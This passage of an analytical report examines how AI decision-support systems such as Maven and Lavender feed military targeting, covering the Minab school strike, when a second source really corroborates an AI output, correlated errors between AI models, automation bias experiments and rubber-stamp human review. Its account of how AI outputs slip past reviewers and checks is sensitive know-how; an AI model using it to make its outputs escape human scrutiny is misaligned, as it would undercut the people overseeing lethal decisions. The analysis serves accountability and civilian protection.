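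The 2019 note is the most frustrating item on this list, but it is not the strongest evidence against the officers who approved the strike. The note was available to the US government as a whole, and the system for gathering information failed to link the databases. An officer at CENTCOM could not have found the note in the target database and had no obvious reason to look for it elsewhere.

That officer could have found the other information without knowing about the note. Orenstein stresses that this was a fixed site, that the change was visible in unclassified satellite images and that the school had been online for years. He finds it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data in these circumstances with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The best defence, that CENTCOM had thousands of targets to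 prepare and little time, is weakened because the United States chose when to start the war and, as the senators' letter points out, the administration had spent weeks planning it.

Orenstein argues that failing to verify the target is itself a violation, separate from the attack on a civilian object. This is his stronger argument. He also argues that a sincere but negligent mistake does not make an attack on a school lawful, though he acknowledges that the US view excuses reasonable errors made in good faith. Even under the US view, a commander who ignored a warning that the data were old would struggle to show that the error was reasonable.

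It is harder to say whether anyone committed a war crime. Orenstein thought it unlikely on the facts known in March, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and there was no evidence that anyone in the targeting chain knew about the school. He thought a prosecution for dereliction of duty, an offence in US military law that can rest on negligence, was more realistic. CNN's later report about the warnings makes the case against commanders more serious, but only if a warning that data are old is close enough to a warning that they are wrong. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

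There may have been one more chance to stop the attack after the first missile hit. Orenstein writes that three missiles hit the compound in rapid succession, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Bloomberg counted two missiles. Neither account establishes whether anyone at CENTCOM could have seen the result of the first impact in time to call off the next.

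### Which check would have exposed the error

Asking a second officer or another AI system to read the same database entry would not have helped. Even a new satellite photograph might not have been enough, because a yard with a painted pitch could belong to a barracks. Albergotti notes that reviewers who expected a military site would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared current images with older ones. A comparison with a picture from 2013 would have shown that the wall and street entrances were new, and these would have been much harder to explain as part of a military site.

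An online search of the location would have been quicker and would have returned the word "school". Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. The search only required looking up what was at the coordinates, whereas in the Belgrade case it depended on guessing what else the building might be.

Software could run such searches for every target. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag discrepancies for a person to review. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a missile store as a school, but analysts would not have to accept the label. At worst, a false label would make them check the target again. An accurate one could have saved more than 150 people at Minab. The display would also have to distinguish "no conflict found" from "not checked", because otherwise staff could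 again assume that the software had checked a target when it hadn't.

The work was manageable even without automation. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each target, comparing two images and searching for the address, 1,000 fixed targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people.

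## When a second source counts as corroboration

Suppose a man lends his phone to his brother, who belongs to an armed group. The brother uses it to call a known commander, and an AI decision-support system flags the phone's owner as a fighter. An analyst looks for other evidence and finds that the phone is at a weapons store at night. The call and the location may come from separate programs, but the loan explains both. A neighbour who has seen the owner working in a bakery all month would be a much better check, because the neighbour's account does not depend on who had the phone.

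Recommendation 13 is to check AI outputs against other intelligence, but it does not specify how different that intelligence has to be. Two sources corroborate each other only to the extent that their errors have different causes. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) expresses this in terms of probability. In the phone example, the condition is that once we know whether the owner is a fighter, one source's report does not help us predict the other's. The phone data fail this test. Even if we know the owner is a civilian, the call to the commander makes the nights at the weapons store less surprising, since both suggest that someone else has the phone.

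A second source is a useful check if it doesn't share a weakness with the first that could plausibly be causing the error in this case. Sharing an assumption is harmless if the assumption is certain enough, as when two cameras both depend on the laws of optics. A second photograph from the same drone is a good check when the concern is a blurred image, but it is useless when the concern is that the tank is a plywood decoy.

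*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes several ways sources can depend on each other. Two doctors who agree on a diagnosis may have read the same test results, trained at the same school or talked to each other beforehand. Experiments suggest that people allow fairly well for a shared background but fail to notice how little a second opinion adds when both opinions rest on the same evidence. Reviewers made this mistake before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when they compared databases that agencies had not built independently.

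### One report that returns as several

In circular reporting, one report arrives through several channels and looks like several independent reports. For example, an informer tells the local police that a house contains rockets. The police tell an allied intelligence service, which passes the claim to a headquarters that already has the informer's original report. If the allied service leaves out where it got the information, the headquarters has two documents that seem to corroborate each other but rest on the same informer's claim.

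Repeated reports from one source can also look like corroboration. The presidential commission that investigated US intelligence on Iraq's weapons found in its *Case Study* that virtually all the information on the country's supposed mobile biological-weapons plants came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. A foreign service questioned him and passed his reports to the DIA, whose officers considered themselves a mere "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed. Short daily briefings on the same topic then made the evidence seem confirmed, even when every report had the same origin.

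By October 2002, analysts also thought that single reports from three other people corroborated Curveball's account. One of them later took back his statement. Another, who was associated with an Iraqi exile group, was already known to be a fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, and by July it was appearing in finished intelligence again.

After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers that the CIA described as probable weapons plants. Curveball was shown photographs of them and said some components resembled those he had described. This could not corroborate his story, because it came from him too. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

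Withdrawing a bad report is harder once software has used it, because deleting the report from the file does not correct scores already calculated from it. Somebody has to find every output that relied on the report and recalculate it. That is possible only with a record of provenance, meaning which data an output rests on, who collected them and when.

### Two models that agree

Asking the same AI system again does little to check its output. In tests where models had to locate objects in images, *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that a second run of the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of the first run's errors. A different model was better at flagging errors.

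Different AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

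Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another. The number of truly independent votes in a panel is roughly

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. No number of extra models with the same correlation could have raised this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

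Results for images are similar. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models answering questions about pictures were worth about three independent voters. On between 1.5% and 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test, models that shared an error outvoted the best model, which was right. The overlap seems to come largely from the training data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that image classifiers with different designs trained on the same pictures made more similar errors than classifiers with the same design trained on different pictures.

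Buying the second system from another supplier is therefore a weak safeguard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that how often two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept only 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If every false claim that fools the better model also fools the other, both will accept 5%, ten times as many. A modest correlation of 0.3 already gives about 2.5%. In experiments with 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading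 the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. Choosing a different kind of model as the second source can easily bring no benefit if that model is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer an easy test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A user gives both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that a building is in military use and that it is not. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test would miss errors that the models make consistently, such as when both have learned the same false label for a school.

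None of these studies used military data, and armed forces now have better models than most of those tested. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found still holds, the remaining mistakes will be more alike, and comparing two models' outputs will catch a smaller share of them.

### How far a second source should change the odds

In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 fighters among 100,000 people, a flag was right 48% of the time because the software flagged 900 fighters and 990 civilians. A second source can change that figure a great deal or not at all. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio:

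likelihood ratio = chance of this report if the person is a fighter ÷ chance of this report if the person is a civilian

The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Before the report, the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are 900 to 990, or about 0.91 to 1.

Suppose a network of local informants, with no access to the phone data, would name 60% of the fighters on the list and 6% of the civilians, a likelihood ratio of 10. The informants would name 540 fighters and about 59 civilians, so 90% of the people whom both they and the software identified would be fighters.

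Suppose the second source is another program that reads the same phone records and produces the same flag. Everyone on the list gets the second flag, fighters and civilians alike, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 48%. An analyst who mistook this program for a separate source as good as the informants would put the chance at 90%.

A second source can also lower the chance that a flagged person is a fighter. If a hospital's staff roster includes 99 of the flagged civilians (10%) and nine of the flagged fighters (1%), a flagged person on the roster has about an 8% chance of being a fighter.

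| Second source | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants who name the person | 10 | 9.1 to 1 | 90% |
| A second program using the same phone data | 1 | 0.91 to 1 | 48% |
| A hospital roster that includes the person | 0.1 | 0.091 to 1 | 8% |

Stegenga and Menon explain that analysts can multiply the ratios of several sources only if the sources are independent in the sense defined above. Most real pairs are partly dependent, so the right answer for them lies between the row for the informants and the row for the second program.

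Commanders will rarely know these ratios, because few armed forces have checked enough old reports against the facts to calculate them. It still helps to ask how often the source would make the same report about a civilian. An informant who suspects every stranger may be honest and still have a ratio close to 1. Even a ratio of 10 leaves 59 civilians among the 599 people in the first row.

Dependent evidence can still be useful. Pilditch and colleagues point out that when a device's reliability is unknown, repeated readings from it can be worth more than one reading from another device, because consistent readings suggest that the device isn't just producing noise.

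### What a merged output hides

Systems like Maven combine many feeds before anyone sees a result. The ICRC warns that when one system merges several analyses into a single output, the user may be left to judge only whether to trust the system.

Suppose a system combines phone data with drone footage and displays a 90% chance that a man is a fighter. A user who doesn't know what went into the figure finds the same footage in another window and treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds appear to rise from 9:1 to 90:1, or about 99%, and the apparent risk of a mistake falls from one in ten to about one in ninety. But the system had already used the footage, so seeing that it looks as expected adds no new information and doesn't count as a second source.

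The officer who assumed that the system had already considered the aid agency's message made the opposite mistake and ignored independent evidence. Listing the system's inputs beside the score, with their dates and origins, would prevent both mistakes. Without that list, even a careful user can only guess whether to count a source.

Double counting can also happen inside the system. If one program scores a man's calls, another scores his movements, and a third multiplies the results as though they were independent, the borrowed phone counts twice before the user sees anything.

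### How intelligence services grade a report

Intelligence officers were dealing with these problems long before AI, and their best-known tool is the Admiralty code, a two-character grade. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the version in a January 2003 NATO standard. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the particular claim. Officers must judge the two separately, because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true.

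| Grade | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A / 1 | Completely reliable | Confirmed by other sources |
| B / 2 | Usually reliable | Probably true |
| C / 3 | Fairly reliable | Possibly true |
| D / 4 | Not usually reliable | Doubtful |
| E / 5 | Unreliable | Improbable |
| F / 6 | Reliability cannot be judged | Truth cannot be judged |

An officer may grade a claim 1 only if it is certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing information. If nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent, the best possible grade is 2. A user who cannot see which data an AI output rests on therefore can't use that output to raise another report's grade to 1.

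The letters suit AI less well. They reflect a source's past record, and F is for a source that nobody has used before. A model just retrained for a new country should arguably start at F there, however well it performed elsewhere.

The numbers are also biased towards what is already on file, because an officer grades a claim 4 or 5 if it conflicts with what earlier reports established about the target. The analyst's 2019 note that a naval site in Minab seemed to have become a school conflicted with years of records, so it could have received a poor grade even though it was right. A poor grade on a contrary report is therefore a reason to look again rather than ignore the report.

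The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets broader rules for all US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and acknowledge significant contrary information. The office approved them again in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must also choose from fixed terms for probability. In the example above, the flag alone would make it a "roughly even chance" (45–55%) that the person is a fighter. The informants would make it "very likely" (80–95%), and the hospital roster would make it "very unlikely" (5–20%).

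The standards distinguish likelihood from an analyst's confidence, which depends on how good the basis for the judgement is, and forbid analysts from combining the two in one sentence. An AI system's "confidence score" blurs this distinction, because a score of 90% does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Human analysts have also had trouble with the term. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) blames the standards for not defining levels of confidence, which left agencies to apply them inconsistently.

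The Intelligence Community's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* comes closest to a rule against circular reporting. Analysts must cite each piece of information and should trace it to the most original usable source. The directive strongly encourages them to add a summary identifying which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". For sources that can change or disappear, such as web pages and chats, the agency must normally keep a record for at least a year.

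These rules cover types of written analysis that the agencies designate, so they may not cover a target proposal on a Maven screen. They also let agencies issue a product without full sourcing in urgent cases, including time-sensitive military operations, if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That delay is reasonable for a report on an enemy's intentions, but US forces could strike about 10,000 targets in 30 days at the rate of 340 a day they reached in Iran.

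### An informant who prompted the search

Suppose an informant names a man as a fighter, an analyst asks the AI system to examine the man's phone, and the system flags him. The informant prompted the search but did not create the phone records, so the flag can still corroborate the tip. If one person in a hundred in the city is a fighter and the tip has a likelihood ratio of 10, the tip raises the chance that he is a fighter from 1% to 9%. The system flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the chance to 90%.

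The result is the same as when the flag came before the informants. Someone may later see "90%" on the screen, remember that an informant also named the man, and mistakenly count the tip a second time.

The way the analyst searches can also make the flag weaker evidence. If the informant supplied the phone number and got it wrong, the flag is about someone else. An analyst who believes the tip may also keep searching until one search produces a flag. Ten separate searches that each wrongly flag 1% of civilians would together flag nearly 10% of them. Even if a real fighter were certain to trigger at least one, the ratio would fall from 90 to about 10, and the chance that the man is a fighter would be only 51%. The target file should therefore record who suggested the search and how many searches found nothing.

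### Two sensors and one decoy

A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to occur in the other. But an enemy can fool both with a dummy rocket launcher that has the right shape and enough metal.

Suppose each sensor detects 90% of real launchers and gives a false alarm at 1% of empty sites, but 5% of the sites without a real launcher contain a decoy that fools both sensors. A detection by one sensor has a likelihood ratio of about 15. If both sensors detect a launcher, an analyst who assumed they were independent would square this ratio and get about 230. The correct figure is about 16, because the second sensor eliminates almost all the random false alarms but none of the decoys.

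Stegenga and Menon use the term "pseudorobustness" for agreement of this kind. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and after preparing the samples in several ways. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artefacts, partly because of newer methods of preserving bacteria. The scientists had probably produced the structures themselves, and both kinds of microscope showed them.

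An analyst using the NATO code could give the claim about the launcher the top credibility rating of 1, since the camera and the radar are different sources. But a decoy could fool both. Better evidence would be something that separates a real launcher from a decoy, such as footage of it firing or a witness who watched men build it from plywood. An attacker who has seen decoys in the area should look for that kind of evidence before adding a third sensor that responds to shape or metal.

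### A source that reports nothing

A source's silence is evidence only if the source would probably have reported something. The informant network in the earlier example names 60% of the flagged fighters and 6% of the flagged civilians, so it fails to name 40% of the fighters and 94% of the civilians. Dividing 40% by 94% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.43, so when the network doesn't name a flagged person, the chance that the person is a fighter falls from 48% to 28%.

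A drone that passes over for one minute might spot a weapon on 2% of the fighters and 0.2% of the civilians. A sighting is then 10 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian, which makes it as strong as a report from the informants. If the drone spots nothing, the chance that the person is a fighter only falls from 48% to 47%, because the drone would miss nearly all the fighters. An analyst who writes "drone saw no weapons" should add how long the drone watched.

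US analysts made a worse mistake in Iraq. When satellite images failed to show mobile weapons equipment at a site described by a source known as Curveball, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it from satellites. The images showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programmes before 1991. When a country may be hiding equipment, failing to find it can be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But if finding the equipment would have raised the odds that it existed, failing to find it had to lower them, at least slightly. Analysts can't use images to test a theory if they count either result in its favour.

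A source's lack of contrary information is not corroboration if nobody consulted the source or if it could not have had the information. The US target database contained no warning of a school at Minab, but nobody had connected the database to the tool in which the analyst had recorded such a warning.

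## Human review that tests an output and review that only approves it

An independent source can expose a mistake only if someone consults it and is free to act on what they find. Suppose an AI decision-support system marks a farmhouse as a rocket store, and an officer has to approve every target. The file contains a report from a patrol that searched the house and found no weapons. The approval step protects the family living there only if the officer's decision depends on the patrol's findings.

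A review can be relied on to catch a wrong output only if it meets four conditions:

- The reviewer sees other evidence, from a source that doesn't share the output's likely errors.
- The reviewer has time to read that evidence and weigh it.
- The reviewer can reject the output without being penalised for it.
- The reviewer checks the fact on which the legality of the attack depends.

A review that misses any one of these can still look thorough. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reviewers at the US European Command had time and authority, but they compared the target's coordinates only with the database entry they came from. Similarly, an officer could spend an afternoon confirming that the coordinates match the farmhouse without discovering that the house is full of onions.

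Penalties for rejecting a target can be informal. If approving a target takes one click, but rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to an irritated colonel, a tired officer will let doubtful targets through. A daily quota has the same effect.

A review that only approves outputs can catch a mistyped grid reference or an obviously excessive casualty estimate, and it makes a named person responsible for the decision. But it adds almost no evidence that the target is lawful.

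### How automation bias works

Even a reviewer with the evidence, time and authority to test an output may show automation bias and follow the machine despite conflicting information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, users overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

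The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The extra effort discouraged corrections even though nobody punished participants for disagreeing, which is why the colonel and the written justification matter.

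Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system gave no alert. If Bloomberg's sources are right that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence by itself, the strike on the school in Minab involved an error of omission. Closer review of each recommendation does little to prevent such errors, because the reviewer has no recommendation to doubt.

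Greater accuracy can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 99 outputs and found nothing wrong may conclude that checking is a waste of time and miss an error in the hundredth.

Following a reliable system is often sensible. It becomes a bias when people rely on the system more than its accuracy justifies, so nobody can identify the bias without knowing how accurate the system is.

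It is less clear how common the bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments with AI that explains its outputs. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three others with that design found much weaker evidence of bias.

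This is encouraging for armed forces, since intelligence analysts are experts too. But the survey's explanation is that the online workers had no incentive to review the advice properly. Even an analyst with years of training may have little incentive to do so if their superiors count only the number of targets approved.

### The aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

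Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the ten rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

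People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. They seem to have trusted an AI in training more than an analyst in training.

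These percentages measure reliance, not error, because some participants changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by looking at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer themselves, and at cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer.

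| When the AI disagreed with the participant | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 3.9% is a share of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The 8% figure is a better guide to the effect of a wrong recommendation, and it comes from a task where the correct answer was visible on the screen.

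The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public comparison group. People who are nearly guessing have less reason to stick to an answer. The groups still differed after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but this doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

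### Distrust, or attachment to a first answer

The cadets' more frequent mistake was to reject good advice. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people discard a machine's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust. As with wrong advice, the share of all disagreements understates how often cadets made this mistake when they had the chance. If they followed wrong advice 8% of the time and did so in 20 cases, the AI was wrong in roughly 240 of the 516 disagreements. It was right in the other 275 or so, and the cadets rejected its advice in 229 of those, or more than four out of five.

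Distrust of machines may not be the main reason cadets rarely changed their answers. Across the experiment, they did so about as rarely after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as from an AI (6.5%). How well tested the adviser was said to be mattered more. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a source described as well tested, and 4.6% of the time after advice from one described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

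Confidence in a first answer could increase automation bias in real targeting. The West Point cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a user of the Maven Smart System sees a yellow box around a vehicle before forming any view of it. If people tend to keep the answer they start with, Maven's users may keep the machine's, and the low rate of automation bias among the cadets may not carry over to them.

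People have died both when operators deferred to an automated system and when they rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and killed three people, partly because of an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

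An instruction to be more sceptical of AI would therefore be too crude. It might have helped the Patriot crews, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to take their system more seriously. Because the law's doubt rules favour civilian status, an output that labels an aircraft as civilian can be reason enough to hold fire, while one that labels it as hostile needs testing.

### The Lavender reports from Gaza

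The best-known allegations of review that only approves concern Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported them in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender analysed data on Gaza's residents and rated most of them from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a proposed target, as a suspected operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

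According to the article, an officer then checked only that the target was male, typically spending about 20 seconds on each person. Officers reportedly relied on this check despite knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the target was a woman, they assumed the system had made a mistake, because they knew of no female operatives. A second program, called Where's Daddy?, then alerted operators when a listed man reached his home, where the attack would take place.

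The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Wolf adds that Israel wants critics to consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI.

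The directives and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because analysts may not have done what the directives required. The officers may also have been describing particular units in the first weeks of the war, when the pressure was greatest. But the military's denial disputes what kind of system Lavender was, and carelessness by individual analysts would not explain that disagreement.

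Later work has not settled the facts. Wolf (2025) calls the article's factual basis debated and uses the system only as an illustration. Kahn and colleagues think that the initial reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, which Wolf also cites to support the claim that officers checked only whether the target was male.

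The two readings are compatible, because reviews could have lasted longer than 20 seconds and still checked only the target's sex. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who chose the threshold bear more of the responsibility and hurried officers bear less, but a civilian wrongly on the list is in the same danger.

### What confirming that a target is male can show

The check does catch one kind of error. If a fighter's phone passes to his sister and the system flags her, an officer who hears a woman's voice will notice. The officer will wrongly confirm the target if the phone passes to the fighter's brother, because the voice is a man's.

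Suppose Lavender flagged 900 fighters, all of them men, and 100 civilians, in line with the reported 10% error rate. The value of the check then depends on how many of the civilians were women.

| Women among the 100 civilians | Civilians left on the list | Share of the list that is civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| None | 100 | 10% |

A system that looks for people who resemble known fighters will probably flag mostly men, so the lower rows are more realistic. Even in the top row, every civilian man stays on the list. Any man passes the check, whether he bakes bread or launches rockets, so its likelihood ratio for a particular man is 1 and it provides no evidence about whether he is a fighter. The check relies on the same assumption about military-age men that Donald Bolduc described in Somalia.

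At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 names an hour. With a 10% error rate, about 18 of them would be civilians.

According to Abraham, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom the system had selected. If so, it is the share of flags that were wrong. But the check reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting from it. A ministry clerk could be affiliated with Hamas, and IHL would still protect him as a civilian unless he took a direct part in hostilities. The share of flagged people who were not lawful targets could therefore have been higher than 10%. That share would also have changed whenever somebody moved the threshold.

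### The four conditions applied to Lavender

If the officers' account is accurate, the review failed partly because the only evidence they had beyond the machine's recommendation was the target's sex, and partly because nobody can read an intelligence file in 20 seconds. They could apparently reject a target only for being a woman. The check also did not address the decisive question of whether the man belonged to an armed group's fighting forces or was taking a direct part in hostilities.

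The review that the Israeli military describes would be a much better test of an output. An independent examination implies that analysts use other evidence, and whether a target meets the legal definition is the right question. Whether analysts had time for this review and could reject a target depended on how their units worked in practice.

Records could show which account is closer to the truth. A military that examined each target independently should have logs of which sources its analysts opened and how many names they rejected. If the system was wrong 10% of the time and analysts rejected 1% of its proposals, they missed at least 90% of its mistakes. A high rejection rate would support the military's account if the analysts gave reasons other than the target's sex.

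A careful review when a name goes on the list also does not remove the need for checks at the time of attack. Where's Daddy? reportedly tracked people to their homes, and Wolf notes that there is no further description of how it did so or what sensors it used. Even if an analyst correctly establishes on Monday that a man is a fighter, somebody still has to confirm on Thursday night that he is the person who entered the house, and assess who else is inside.

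Review also cannot make up for every missing precaution at the earlier stages that Wolf describes. If the software counts poorly chosen features as signs of membership, it can make thousands of similar mistakes, and an officer who sees one name at a time will find it hard to notice the pattern.

### What Congress heard in September 2026

Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. According to a summary by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, the article concludes that the growing problem is whether the decision-maker has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. It adds that the faster pace makes it hard to tell whether an operator really distinguished a lawful target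 from an unlawful one before a strike.

Three of the four conditions concern time, information and authority. The other, checking the right fact, is easy to forget because adding staff or slowing the pace won't meet it. The repeated reviews of the Minab school didn't meet it because none of them established what the building had become.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan congressional body, held the hearing. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Defense Department. The commission placed Abraham's article on Lavender in the record, along with the ICRC submission that contains recommendation 13.

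The closest thing to an official position predates the hearing. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling a Senate committee that spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead". Hegseth named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. His remarks explain why the department wants speed, but do not address whether the people approving targets can keep up.

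Others have defended the existing process in more detail. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision, as US Army doctrine requires. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the site that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

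That distinction is sound as far as formal authority goes, because a commander who can refuse a target still controls the decision. But a list of the people who must sign does not show what any of them looked at. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. She doubts that people who double-check an AI's work can catch every mistake. She is surely right, but no form of review catches every mistake, and catching half of them would still save many lives.

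US policy does little to require even that. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that recommend targets. They attribute this omission to a flawed assumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they only influence the use of force. In their view, people under time pressure struggle to verify the recommendations independently because so many arrive so quickly.

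The pressure comes partly from staffing choices. Some of the time AI saves could go into checking its outputs, but only if commanders assign people to do it.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in November, lists questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. A particularly useful question would be what share of AI-proposed targets reviewers reject, and why. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is testing its proposals. Congress could tell which by comparing the rate with the number of mistakes that investigators found after the strikes.

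## Decisions on whom to detain

An officer who doubts an AI recommendation to detain someone can question that person about it, which is impossible if an air strike has killed them. In detention decisions, any legal duty to check the AI's output comes from the rules on whom a state may hold, on what grounds and for how long.

### What a state must show

In a war between states, captured members of the enemy's armed forces become prisoners of war under the Third Geneva Convention. *GC IV*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that their captors may hold them until active hostilities end without showing that any individual prisoner is dangerous. Soldiers have a right to fight, and many have a duty to rejoin their forces if they can, so their status alone makes them a threat.

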